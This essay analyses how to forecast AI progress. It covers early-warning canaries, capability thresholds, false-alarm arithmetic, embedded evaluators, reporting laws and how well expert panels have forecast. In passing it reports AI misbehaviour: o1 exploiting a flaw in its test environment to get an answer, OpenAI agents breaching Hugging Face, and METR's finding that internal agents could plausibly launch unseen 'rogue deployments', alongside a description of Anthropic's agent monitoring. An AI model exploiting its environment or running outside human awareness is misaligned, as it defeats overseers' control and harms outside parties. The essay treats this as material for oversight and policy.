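| First Critical model | OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule this out for Astra | 25 days |

Forecasters in AI Digest's survey also expected rapid progress in hacking, but they underestimated the 2025 Cybench result. The survey had no question about whether a model would attack an outside company.

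The most useful warning probably came in 2024, during a hacking test of o1. The model could not reach its target because the target had failed to start, so it exploited a mistake in the test's set-up to get the answer another way. OpenAI described this openly, and nothing outside the test was harmed. A panel that had asked "What else?" at that point could have recommended that companies check the isolation of their agents before every hacking test. It would not have needed to predict the date of the first serious escape, because the checks would have taken little effort even if the danger had been ten years away.

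## What early signs could give warning, and who can see them?

OpenAI's 2024 report on o1 could have been an early sign of the Hugging Face breach, but only for someone already watching for that kind of behaviour. An early sign is an observable event that forecasters choose in advance because they expect it to come before a larger one. To choose well, they need some idea of which abilities lead to others.

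### Mapping which abilities come first

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding early warning signs, which it calls canaries after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. Experts list the abilities that an important event would require, then draw an arrow from each ability to the ones it helps make possible. An ability is a canary if it has many outgoing arrows, or if it is a bottleneck, meaning that something important can't be reached without it.

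Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the mental skills that economically useful work requires. They started from interviews in which 25 experts, from fields such as computer science and neuroscience, named the main limitations of existing machine learning. This is a sensible use of experts because it asks about problems they already know rather than a distant future. The interviews produced 34 limitations, and Cremer and Whittlestone turned each into a milestone. For example, the inability to learn continuously became the ability to do so.

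One of the three canaries is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. Five arrows lead out of it, and one leads in from the ability to form compact, abstract representations, because raw sights and sounds are too bulky to store.

| Later ability | Why it needs flexible memory |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old data | The system has to retrieve what it stored and alter it |
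| Learning from changing data | Stored knowledge has to change as new data arrive |
| Learning continuously | The same applies over a longer period |
| Acting where rewards come late | The system has to remember what it did and what followed |
| Reasoning by analogy | It has to compare a new observation with earlier ones |

The other early warning signs are the ability to recognise things that nobody can see directly, such as another person's intentions, and a kind of representation that lets a system apply the same idea to different things.

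Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves and call it far from definitive. It has not held up very well. They expected the third canary to underpin abilities including grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models have since mastered grammar and reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, without anyone first announcing a breakthrough in slotting things into ideas. The networks may have learned to do this during training without anyone noticing. Whether or not they did, a panel waiting for this canary would have had no warning, because the map included no test for it.

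"Flexible memory" is also too vague to test. Today's models can save notes and consult them later, and people could disagree about whether that counts. A panel would have to replace the phrase with a task and a pass mark. For example, a system might have to learn a company's new filing procedure on Monday and apply it correctly on Friday, after hundreds of unrelated jobs and without retraining.

The method is probably more useful for narrower events, such as voter manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone's other example. They would begin by asking people who run online influence campaigns what still holds them back. If the campaigners say that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot, language experts can map the skills a more convincing bot would need. Campaigners know their own obstacles far better than anyone knows the obstacles to human-level AI.

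Even a correct arrow doesn't show when the abilities it points to will arrive. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that a canary might appear only shortly before the abilities that depend on it, and they suggest adding time estimates to later maps. A panel could ask its experts to estimate a range of months for each arrow, and give priority to canaries that leave enough time to act.

### Thresholds in safety policies

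AI developers have a more formal kind of early sign, the capability thresholds in their safety policies. A threshold combines a test of an ability close to the dangerous one, a margin meant to set off the alarm before a model reaches the danger level, and an action the company has promised to take when the alarm goes off.

The size of the margin matters less than how long it lasts compared with the time between tests. Suppose a company tests its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and sets the alarm at a sixth of the effective compute it thinks the dangerous ability needs. The Epoch AI figures on computing power and algorithms imply that effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes nine months and a fourfold increase takes seven. If a model falls just short of the alarm on one test, the next test comes seven months later, two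 months before models reach the danger level. Testing every three months would leave at least six months.

Companies can also leave a safety margin by acting while they are still unsure, as OpenAI did when it treated a model as High in cybersecurity without having established that it was. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is what METR calls an early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. This work takes months, so a warning that comes only when the danger has arrived is nearly useless.

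A company can have a clear threshold and a serious plan and still not know whether it has crossed the threshold, because the test is often the weakest of the three. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report on this kind of risk did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

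### How often would the alarm be false?

Setting a threshold lower brings earlier warnings, but also more false alarms. Suppose that some damaging event has a 5 per cent chance of happening this year. A sign appears beforehand in 80 per cent of years with the event, and also appears in 10 per cent of years without it. In 1,000 such years, the numbers would be:

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
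|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No event | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Someone who sees the sign is in one of the 135 years in the first column, so the chance of the event is now

40 ÷ 135 = 30 per cent.

The sign raises the yearly risk sixfold, from 5 per cent to about 30, but seven alarms in ten are still false because years without the event are so much more common that false alarms in a small share of them outnumber the true ones. For an event with a yearly chance of only 0.5 per cent, the same sign would raise the risk to about 4 per cent. The sign's absence is also useful, since it lowers the original 5 per cent risk to about 1 per cent.

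A second, equally reliable sign would raise the probability from 30 per cent to 77 per cent if it were independent of the first. Two benchmark scores from one model are not independent, since a flaw in the model's training data could inflate both. A test result and a report of real criminal use are closer to being independent.

### When 30 per cent is enough

Whether to act on a 30 per cent risk depends on what the action costs and what would be lost by waiting. Suppose a group of hospitals can spend $10 million on a security overhaul that would prevent $50 million of damage if a certain kind of attack came. The overhaul is worth the money if the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. At 5 per cent it prevents an expected $2.5 million of damage, which is less than it costs, and at 30 per cent it prevents an expected $15 million. A $1 million precaution that prevented the same damage would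 break even at 2 per cent, so the hospitals should take it without waiting for a warning sign.

After the first sign, they could also wait for a second, independent one. There is a 31 per cent chance that it appears and they pay for the overhaul, and a 6 per cent chance that the attack comes without it. If waiting does not make the overhaul late, the average cost in millions of dollars is

(0.31 × 10) + (0.06 × 50) = 6.1.

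Starting the overhaul at once costs $10 million, while waiting has an expected cost of about $6 million, so waiting is better. But if half of the attacks that follow a second sign would arrive before the delayed overhaul was finished, waiting would add about $6 million of expected damage. That would bring its total to $12 million, and the hospitals should start immediately. The probability is 30 per cent in both cases, and only the time available differs.

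Organisations can also respond in stages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes how Anthropic monitors about 30,000 AI agents inside the company. In August 2026 an automatic monitor blocked roughly one agent decision in 47,000. A second system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand for further review, and about 50 urgent cases a week went to people. A false alarm at the first stage has only minor consequences, so Anthropic can tolerate many of them.

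Cremer and Whittlestone would also set a low bar for what counts as a canary, because spending slightly too much on monitoring is better than missing something important. That bar is right for monitoring, but only a stronger sign would justify an expensive overhaul.

### Why fix the signs beforehand?

After any disaster, people can find something that came before it. If a panel keeps an informal eye on 20 unrelated signs, each of which appears in 10 per cent of quiet years, the chance of seeing at least one in a quiet year is

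1 − 0.9^20 = 88 per cent.

A panel member who is already worried can nearly always find a sign to point to, and a sceptic can explain away each sign just as easily. To prevent this, the panel should write down in advance which test it will use, what score counts as a warning, who will run the test, and what the panel will recommend if that score is reached.

The panel should also write down the two rates, which were 80 and 10 per cent in the example. Its members have to estimate them, because AI has caused too few large disruptions to provide a record. These estimates can change the decision. If the sign appeared in 20 per cent of quiet years instead of 10, it would raise the risk to only 17 per cent, and the hospitals' $10 million overhaul would no longer be worth it. Tests on cases where the event cannot happen would help, as they did for the precursor alarms inside small networks, but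 nobody can run a country's economy thirty times from different random starts.

People can disagree about whether a vague threshold has been crossed even when they share the same evidence. Anthropic's threshold for faster research rests partly on judgement. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, based on findings by her METR colleagues, though those colleagues called this only plausible in their own review. A numerical score would leave less room for argument, but a company could then tailor its work to the score.

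### Developers see the signs first

Developers can see early signs before outsiders do, because they can test a model while they are still training it and then keep it private for months. One of the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's study finished training in July 2026, about four months before METR published its results, so a panel that relied on released models would have seen the acceleration late.

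Public documents may also leave out a company's doubts. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but 2 was the level that mattered for the threshold, and readers needed to know that the company might already have reached it.

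Policymakers can miss public signs as well. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that the main advances of 2025 were in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers have no reason to use. The new models seemed much like the old ones to people who only asked a chatbot ordinary questions. Official reports also fall behind. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an early update to the 2025 International AI Safety Report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to 25 per cent since the start of the year.

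A panel can deal with these delays itself by publishing more often and asking members to use the newest systems in their own work. But it can't see unreleased models unless the companies give it access or the law requires them to.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most direct remedy is to put outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers.

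This should be a large improvement on some earlier reviews. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers have to rely on how Anthropic used its power rather than on any limit to that power. METR had better terms for its study of research speed. It could disclose whether its findings depended on Anthropic's redactions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

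Evaluators who visit several companies can compare them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reached a conclusion that nobody could have drawn from published benchmark scores: AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

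Mother Jones doubts that these arrangements are independent enough. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but METR still has access only if the companies choose to give it. One co-author of the Anthropic study received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and has since changed its rules to require researchers who receive such offers to withdraw. It also acknowledged in May that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

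METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies and is open about the terms of its work. That deals with direct financial pressure, but METR still depends on the companies for access. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even if the company doesn't pay it. Guaranteed access for a fixed period, which the company couldn't end after an unwelcome finding, would help more than further disclosure.

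### Reporting duties and the White House accord

Laws can require companies to report what they might prefer to keep private. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The second duty is more useful for early warning because it covers models that the public hasn't seen. However, the companies write these assessments themselves, and a panel outside government would not normally see the reports because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

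New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A report of one incident may be the best early sign of a worse one, if officials share it with people who can act on it.

The European Union's AI Act can require notice earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain level of training compute, which may be before training ends. The EU set that level at 10^25 operations in 2024, and leading models now routinely pass it, so a notice reveals little about what is new in a model. Companies can also sign the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories forecast, where possible, when they will have a model that exceeds the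 highest level of risk any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts come from people who know the companies' plans, and the Commission could later score them for accuracy.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has less force because it is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own threshold, but nobody can compel the company to publish that finding or act on it.

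Evaluators embedded in AI companies can see the most, but only with the companies' permission. State and European officials can demand information, but they depend heavily on companies' own reports. A law giving evaluators a right of entry, as bank examiners have, would remove the worst weakness of each. It would still leave open what evaluators may tell everyone else.

### Secrets that could help rivals

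Companies have an interest in keeping research methods private. The public may share that interest if the details would help rivals go faster, as Sam McCandlish argued in defence of Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI's experience with o1 suggests that even revealing a result can help competitors, because once they know that something works, they will spend more on finding out how. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model, R1, about four months after o1's first version.

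Cremer and Whittlestone's maps pose the same danger, as they acknowledge, because a good map of which abilities unlock others is also a list of promising research projects. They think the benefits of public debate probably outweigh this. A panel could reasonably compromise by publishing the test and the score that would count as a warning, but withholding the technical reasons for an arrow on the map if researchers don't already know them.

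Much of the information that outsiders need is less sensitive than the method behind an advance. A government that knows the rate of progress can prepare for faster progress without knowing the cause. Someone must know the cause to judge whether the pace will last, but that could be a small group bound to confidentiality. The public would have to trust the group's judgement, so its members' independence would matter even more.

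Companies can also publish more than they often do. Anthropic has released estimates of how much research Claude leads and, according to Business Today, has called on other laboratories to publish comparable figures, although no standard method exists yet. In November, OpenAI published data on its own research that Mother Jones considers richer than what METR could release about Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI's rate of progress had risen only slightly.

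## What have standing expert panels achieved?

Outside evaluators may learn what is happening inside an AI company, but most governments never see their evidence. These governments depend on expert panels that read publicly available material and try to agree on what it means. Four such panels have addressed the pace of AI.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study (AI100) grew out of the panel of 2008–09. According to its website, a standing committee recruits a new study panel every five years, and each panel answers the same questions. AAAI, the society behind the original panel, convened another in 2024 under its president, Francesca Rossi. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio has led it from the start. The newest body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which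 the General Assembly created in August 2025 by resolution 79/325.

| | AI100 | AAAI panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Follow AI and its effects on society for a century | Advise on the future of AI research | Summarise evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Summarise evidence on opportunities and risks |
| Members | 12 in 2026 | 25 | More than 100 in 2026 | 40 |
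| Probabilities and dates | Very few | Survey percentages without dates | Some dated trends, no probabilities | Trends, mostly without dates |
| Disagreement | One agreed text | A survey shows the split | The text describes opposing views | Broad consensus, and members need not endorse every point |
| Time between reports | Five years | No fixed interval | One year, with updates | One year, with briefs |

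None of the four panels can make a company hand over unpublished results. Some of their members work for technology companies and may know more than they are allowed to disclose.

### What Stanford's panels expected

The first AI100 report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", came out in September 2016. According to Grosz and Stone, it examines eight areas of city life that AI was already starting to affect. One was transport, where the panel expected self-driving cars to become commonplace soon. It cited someone else's forecast that people would adopt them widely by 2020, so nobody on the panel had to defend that date. In 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, was only beginning to offer driverless rides to the general public, in the suburbs of Phoenix. The panel was right about the direction but years too early.

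The 2016 panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely "in the near future". METR's 2026 finding about rogue deployments may prove the panel wrong, depending on how many years "the near future" is taken to cover.

AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the second panel's report, described the study as unique because it was repeated regularly and gave an "insider's" perspective, its members having worked on AI or its effects for many years. The panel listed independent mathematical discovery among the challenges that AI had yet to meet. It also doubted that AI would acquire common-sense reasoning, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news article on the third report. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months after the 2021 report. Few people would defend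 the panel's doubt about common sense now, but the panel had not tied it to any test, so nobody can say exactly when events refuted it.

The third panel, under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published its report on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve conclusions. One is that even five years ago, few people predicted where AI would be today. Another is that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed to be beyond its abilities.

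It is too strong to say, as Wooldridge does in SVVN's translation, that nobody foresaw the success of language models or how fast they would spread. Daniel Kokotajlo published a mostly accurate scenario in August 2021, one month before the second AI100 report. He was not on the panel, and a panel of established researchers would probably not have chosen him.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge was due to give a talk on 18 November revisiting the 2021 predictions and asking why insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. This was probably partly because insiders knew the faults of the 2021 models too well. A researcher who has spent years studying common sense can list a model's errors, and may easily assume that fixing each one takes a new idea. GPT-3's developers made the same mistake about the Word in Context test.

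The new panel thinks that scaling is running short of good data and affordable computing power, and that the next phase will rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Reasoning models had been driving progress since late 2024, so part of this had already happened. The rest has no date or measure, so readers can't tell whether the panel expects the ECI to rise by 5 points next year or by 15. METR, which saw no bottleneck likely to stop Anthropic within a year, could also be right if new methods make up for what scaling no longer delivers.

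The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. It was out of date on the day of publication, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for faster AI research.

Its last conclusion is that, if the pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five. A panel can use past surprises to decide how wide to make its next forecast ranges. Suppose a panel had given 80 per cent ranges for many quantities in 2021, and only half of the results fell inside them. If its errors were roughly bell-shaped, its next ranges should be about 1.9 times as wide. The 2021 panel gave no such ranges, so the 2026 panel could not work out how much less confident to be.

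### A survey question without a deadline

AAAI's panel published *Future of AI Research* in March 2025. Its 25 members gave their views on seventeen subjects, including reasoning, safety and hardware, and surveyed the wider field. Of the 475 people who responded, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

This result received a lot of attention, and it shows how opinion was divided, which AI100's single agreed text does not. But it is hard to use, because the question had no deadline and "current approaches" could be read in very different ways. By early 2025 companies were already training reasoning models, and someone who counted those as current would answer differently from someone who had in mind only larger versions of GPT-4. Even if AGI does arrive, the 76 per cent could fairly say they were right,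 because any system that produced it would contain some new element.

Nor does the figure mean that the field saw a 24 per cent chance of success. Suppose that the 76 per cent each put the chance at 10 per cent, and the others at 60. The average is

(0.76 × 10) + (0.24 × 60) = 22 per cent.

"Unlikely" could also mean a 40 per cent chance. If the doubters meant 40 per cent and the others meant 90, the average is 52 per cent. The published result is compatible with both 22 and 52 per cent, and a government would plan very differently for each.

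AAAI's two panels on AI's future were sixteen years apart, and neither made a forecast that the other could have graded. AAAI could instead have asked every year for the probability that a system built on a transformer would pass a named set of tests by the end of 2030.

### When a yearly report is too slow

The International AI Safety Report comes out much more often. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. Bengio's team describes the evidence without recommending policies, and normally sets out both sides where experts disagree. For example, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) fairly describes the dispute over whether larger models and refined techniques would be enough for rapid progress, or whether reliability and factual accuracy needed new breakthroughs. It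 doesn't give the number of experts on each side or how sure they are.

Even a yearly cycle proved too slow, so an early update on capabilities came out in October 2025, followed by one on safeguards in November. These updates helped, but OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only two days after the 2026 report came out, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after the report.

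The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that events since January 2025 have largely matched the rapid progress that its previous edition described. That is true, but the previous edition had said that capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, so nearly any result would have matched one of the three. The 2026 edition is similarly broad about the years to 2030, considering it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. A careful expert might well agree, but this would help a minister only if the report also estimated how likely each outcome is.

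The 2026 edition is more useful on unpredictable abilities. It warns that models sometimes gain capabilities that nobody predicted, and that tests before release do not reliably show how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". Regulators who plan to rely on pre-release tests therefore have good reason to monitor models after release too. But "sometimes" could mean one ability in three or one in thirty, and researchers have now made enough forecasts of individual abilities to attempt a rough count of how many were missed.

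### Forty members from 37 countries

The UN panel's main advantage is its standing with governments. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran and Israel, and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. They point out in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A small country's ministry can benefit a good deal from a free, competent summary by people it had some part in choosing.

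Choosing members to represent the world is different, however, from choosing those who know the most about AI. According to the same report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. The panel lists two members from each country, a tenth of its membership in total. The imbalance is smaller than these figures suggest because members can work outside their own countries. Silvio Savarese, listed under Italy, is chief scientist of the American software company Salesforce. The panel also lacks political support from the United States, where it needs it most. The United States voted against the members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2.

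The resolution also limits the panel to non-military matters. The third AI100 panel, which has no such limit, concluded that military AI had gone from speculation to transforming current wars. A panel that must leave out military AI can't list every disruptive advance.

The preliminary report came out in July 2026, eleven months after the resolution. The panel warned that nobody could guarantee AI agents would follow instructions, that evidence of violations was accumulating, and that interactions between many agents might create new risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month. The panel had identified the right danger, but its warning came too late for anyone to act on before the breach, and it did not indicate how soon such an event might happen.

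The panel plans to revise the report through the year and publish thematic briefs as developments arise. Briefs could reach governments in weeks if 40 people don't have to negotiate every sentence. The panel's consensus rule should help, since members need only agree broadly and don't have to endorse every point. But this also means readers can't tell which members doubted which points.

Governments should also be careful about treating agreement between panels as confirmation. The United Nations panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. The International AI Safety Report had already used the phrase. The idea is good, but Bengio leads both projects, and both draw on much the same published research. If that research is wrong about something, both panels will probably be wrong too.

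### Forecasts that someone could mark

The clearest forecast from any of the four is in the interim safety report of 2024. It projected that, if recent trends continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest models published in 2023, with training methods that were 3 to 20 times more efficient. Over three years, compute would multiply by 3.4 to 4.6 each year and efficiency by 1.4 to 2.7.

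Epoch AI's later estimates were 3.6 times a year for compute and 3 times for efficiency. If those rates held for all three years, the totals would be

3.6³ = 47 times the compute and 3³ = 27 times the efficiency.

The compute figure is inside the forecast range and the efficiency figure is above it. The compute forecast looks good, but the efficiency forecast looks somewhat cautious, which is the same mistake Ajeya Cotra made in 2020. The final scoring can't be done until the end of the year, and it will probably rely on outside estimates because companies now seldom publish their training compute.

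The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated the forecast but replaced its range with the upper end, roughly 100 times by the end of 2026, and added a figure of 10,000 times by 2030. Growth of 3.6 times a year gives less than half of the 2026 figure, so the change probably made the forecast worse.

All these figures are about what companies put into their models, so a government that knew them in 2024 would still not have known whether to expect better chatbots or automated hackers. The forecasts also depend on trends continuing, and the team didn't estimate how likely that was, so it could excuse a miss by saying the trends had changed.

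The United Nations panel came close to a forecast of abilities. It cites research in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, and says that at this rate agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The panel could have replaced "soon" with dates. In May 2026 the measured 80 per cent horizon was about 3.1 hours. Reaching a 40-hour working week takes

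log₂(40 ÷ 3.1) = 3.7 doublings,

which is 15 months at the faster rate and 26 at the slower. The panel could have written that, on current trends, AI would reliably do a programmer's week of well-specified work at some time between August 2027 and July 2028, and added the probability that the trends would last.

Fear of embarrassment may be one reason why panels avoid making forecasts that can be checked, but other groups make them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives numerical forecasts every month. The investment firm Air Street Capital ends each edition of its State of AI Report with predictions for the coming year, and later grades them in public. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One partial hit was a prediction that opposition to data centres would grow and would affect the results of the 2026 elections. The opposition grew, but the firm did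 not give itself full marks for the predicted effect on the elections.

A hit rate of 48 per cent cannot be judged without knowing how probable each prediction was, since it would be excellent for unlikely events and poor for near-certain ones. The firm also chooses its own questions and marks its own answers. Still, its readers can see where it went wrong, whereas AI100's readers have to search three long reports for claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

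The best argument for a standing panel is that it can compare its answers with earlier ones. Wooldridge's panel could do this with the answers from 2021 because AI100 asks the same questions each time. AI100 also gave rise to the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI whose ninth edition is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). A yearly index can record what changed between two AI100 reports, but not what the panelists expected in the meantime.

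### Is the climate panel a good model?

People often describe the UN's AI panel as AI's equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies founded in 1988. Hundreds of scientists write each IPCC assessment from published research. Delegates from member governments then approve its summary line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for a government to reject the findings afterwards. The AI panel has no such procedure, so it can publish faster, but governments can ignore its findings more easily.

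The IPCC has shown that a large, cautious and political body can make forecasts that people can check. In 1990 it projected that the world would warm by about 0.3 degrees Celsius a decade (with a range of 0.2 to 0.5) if emissions kept growing as usual. Warming since then has been roughly 0.2 degrees a decade, at the bottom of the range, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the panel had assumed. Because the IPCC stated that assumption, later readers could separate errors about emissions from errors about the climate. An AI panel could do the same by giving a separate forecast for each assumed rate of growth in training compute.

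The IPCC also defines its probability terms with numbers. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90. Doing the same would improve all four AI bodies' reports with almost no effort, though the numbers should appear beside the words. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports, readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 per cent.

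The climate panel's pace would also suit AI badly. Its full assessments come five to nine years apart, and even its special report on 1.5 degrees of warming was published almost three years after it was requested. This is tolerable for the climate, which changes slowly, but a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year and about 260,000-fold in six.

The more serious problem is that a panel seeking consensus can leave poorly understood dangers out of its main forecast. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any rapid change in the flow of the great ice sheets, because the IPCC judged the research too weak to quantify it. The next assessment, six years later, included an estimate for ice flow, and the range rose to 26 to 82 centimetres. The IPCC had stated the omission openly in 2007,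 but many readers remember only the range. An AI panel that worked this way would publish a careful forecast of steady progress and mention sudden acceleration only in a footnote, although governments need the most help with that possibility.

AI panels also have less public data to check their forecasts against than the climate panel does. Anyone can check the 1990 projection because weather services have measured temperatures for over a century and publish the results. To check a forecast of training compute, or of the share of AI research that AI does, people would need figures that many companies keep secret.
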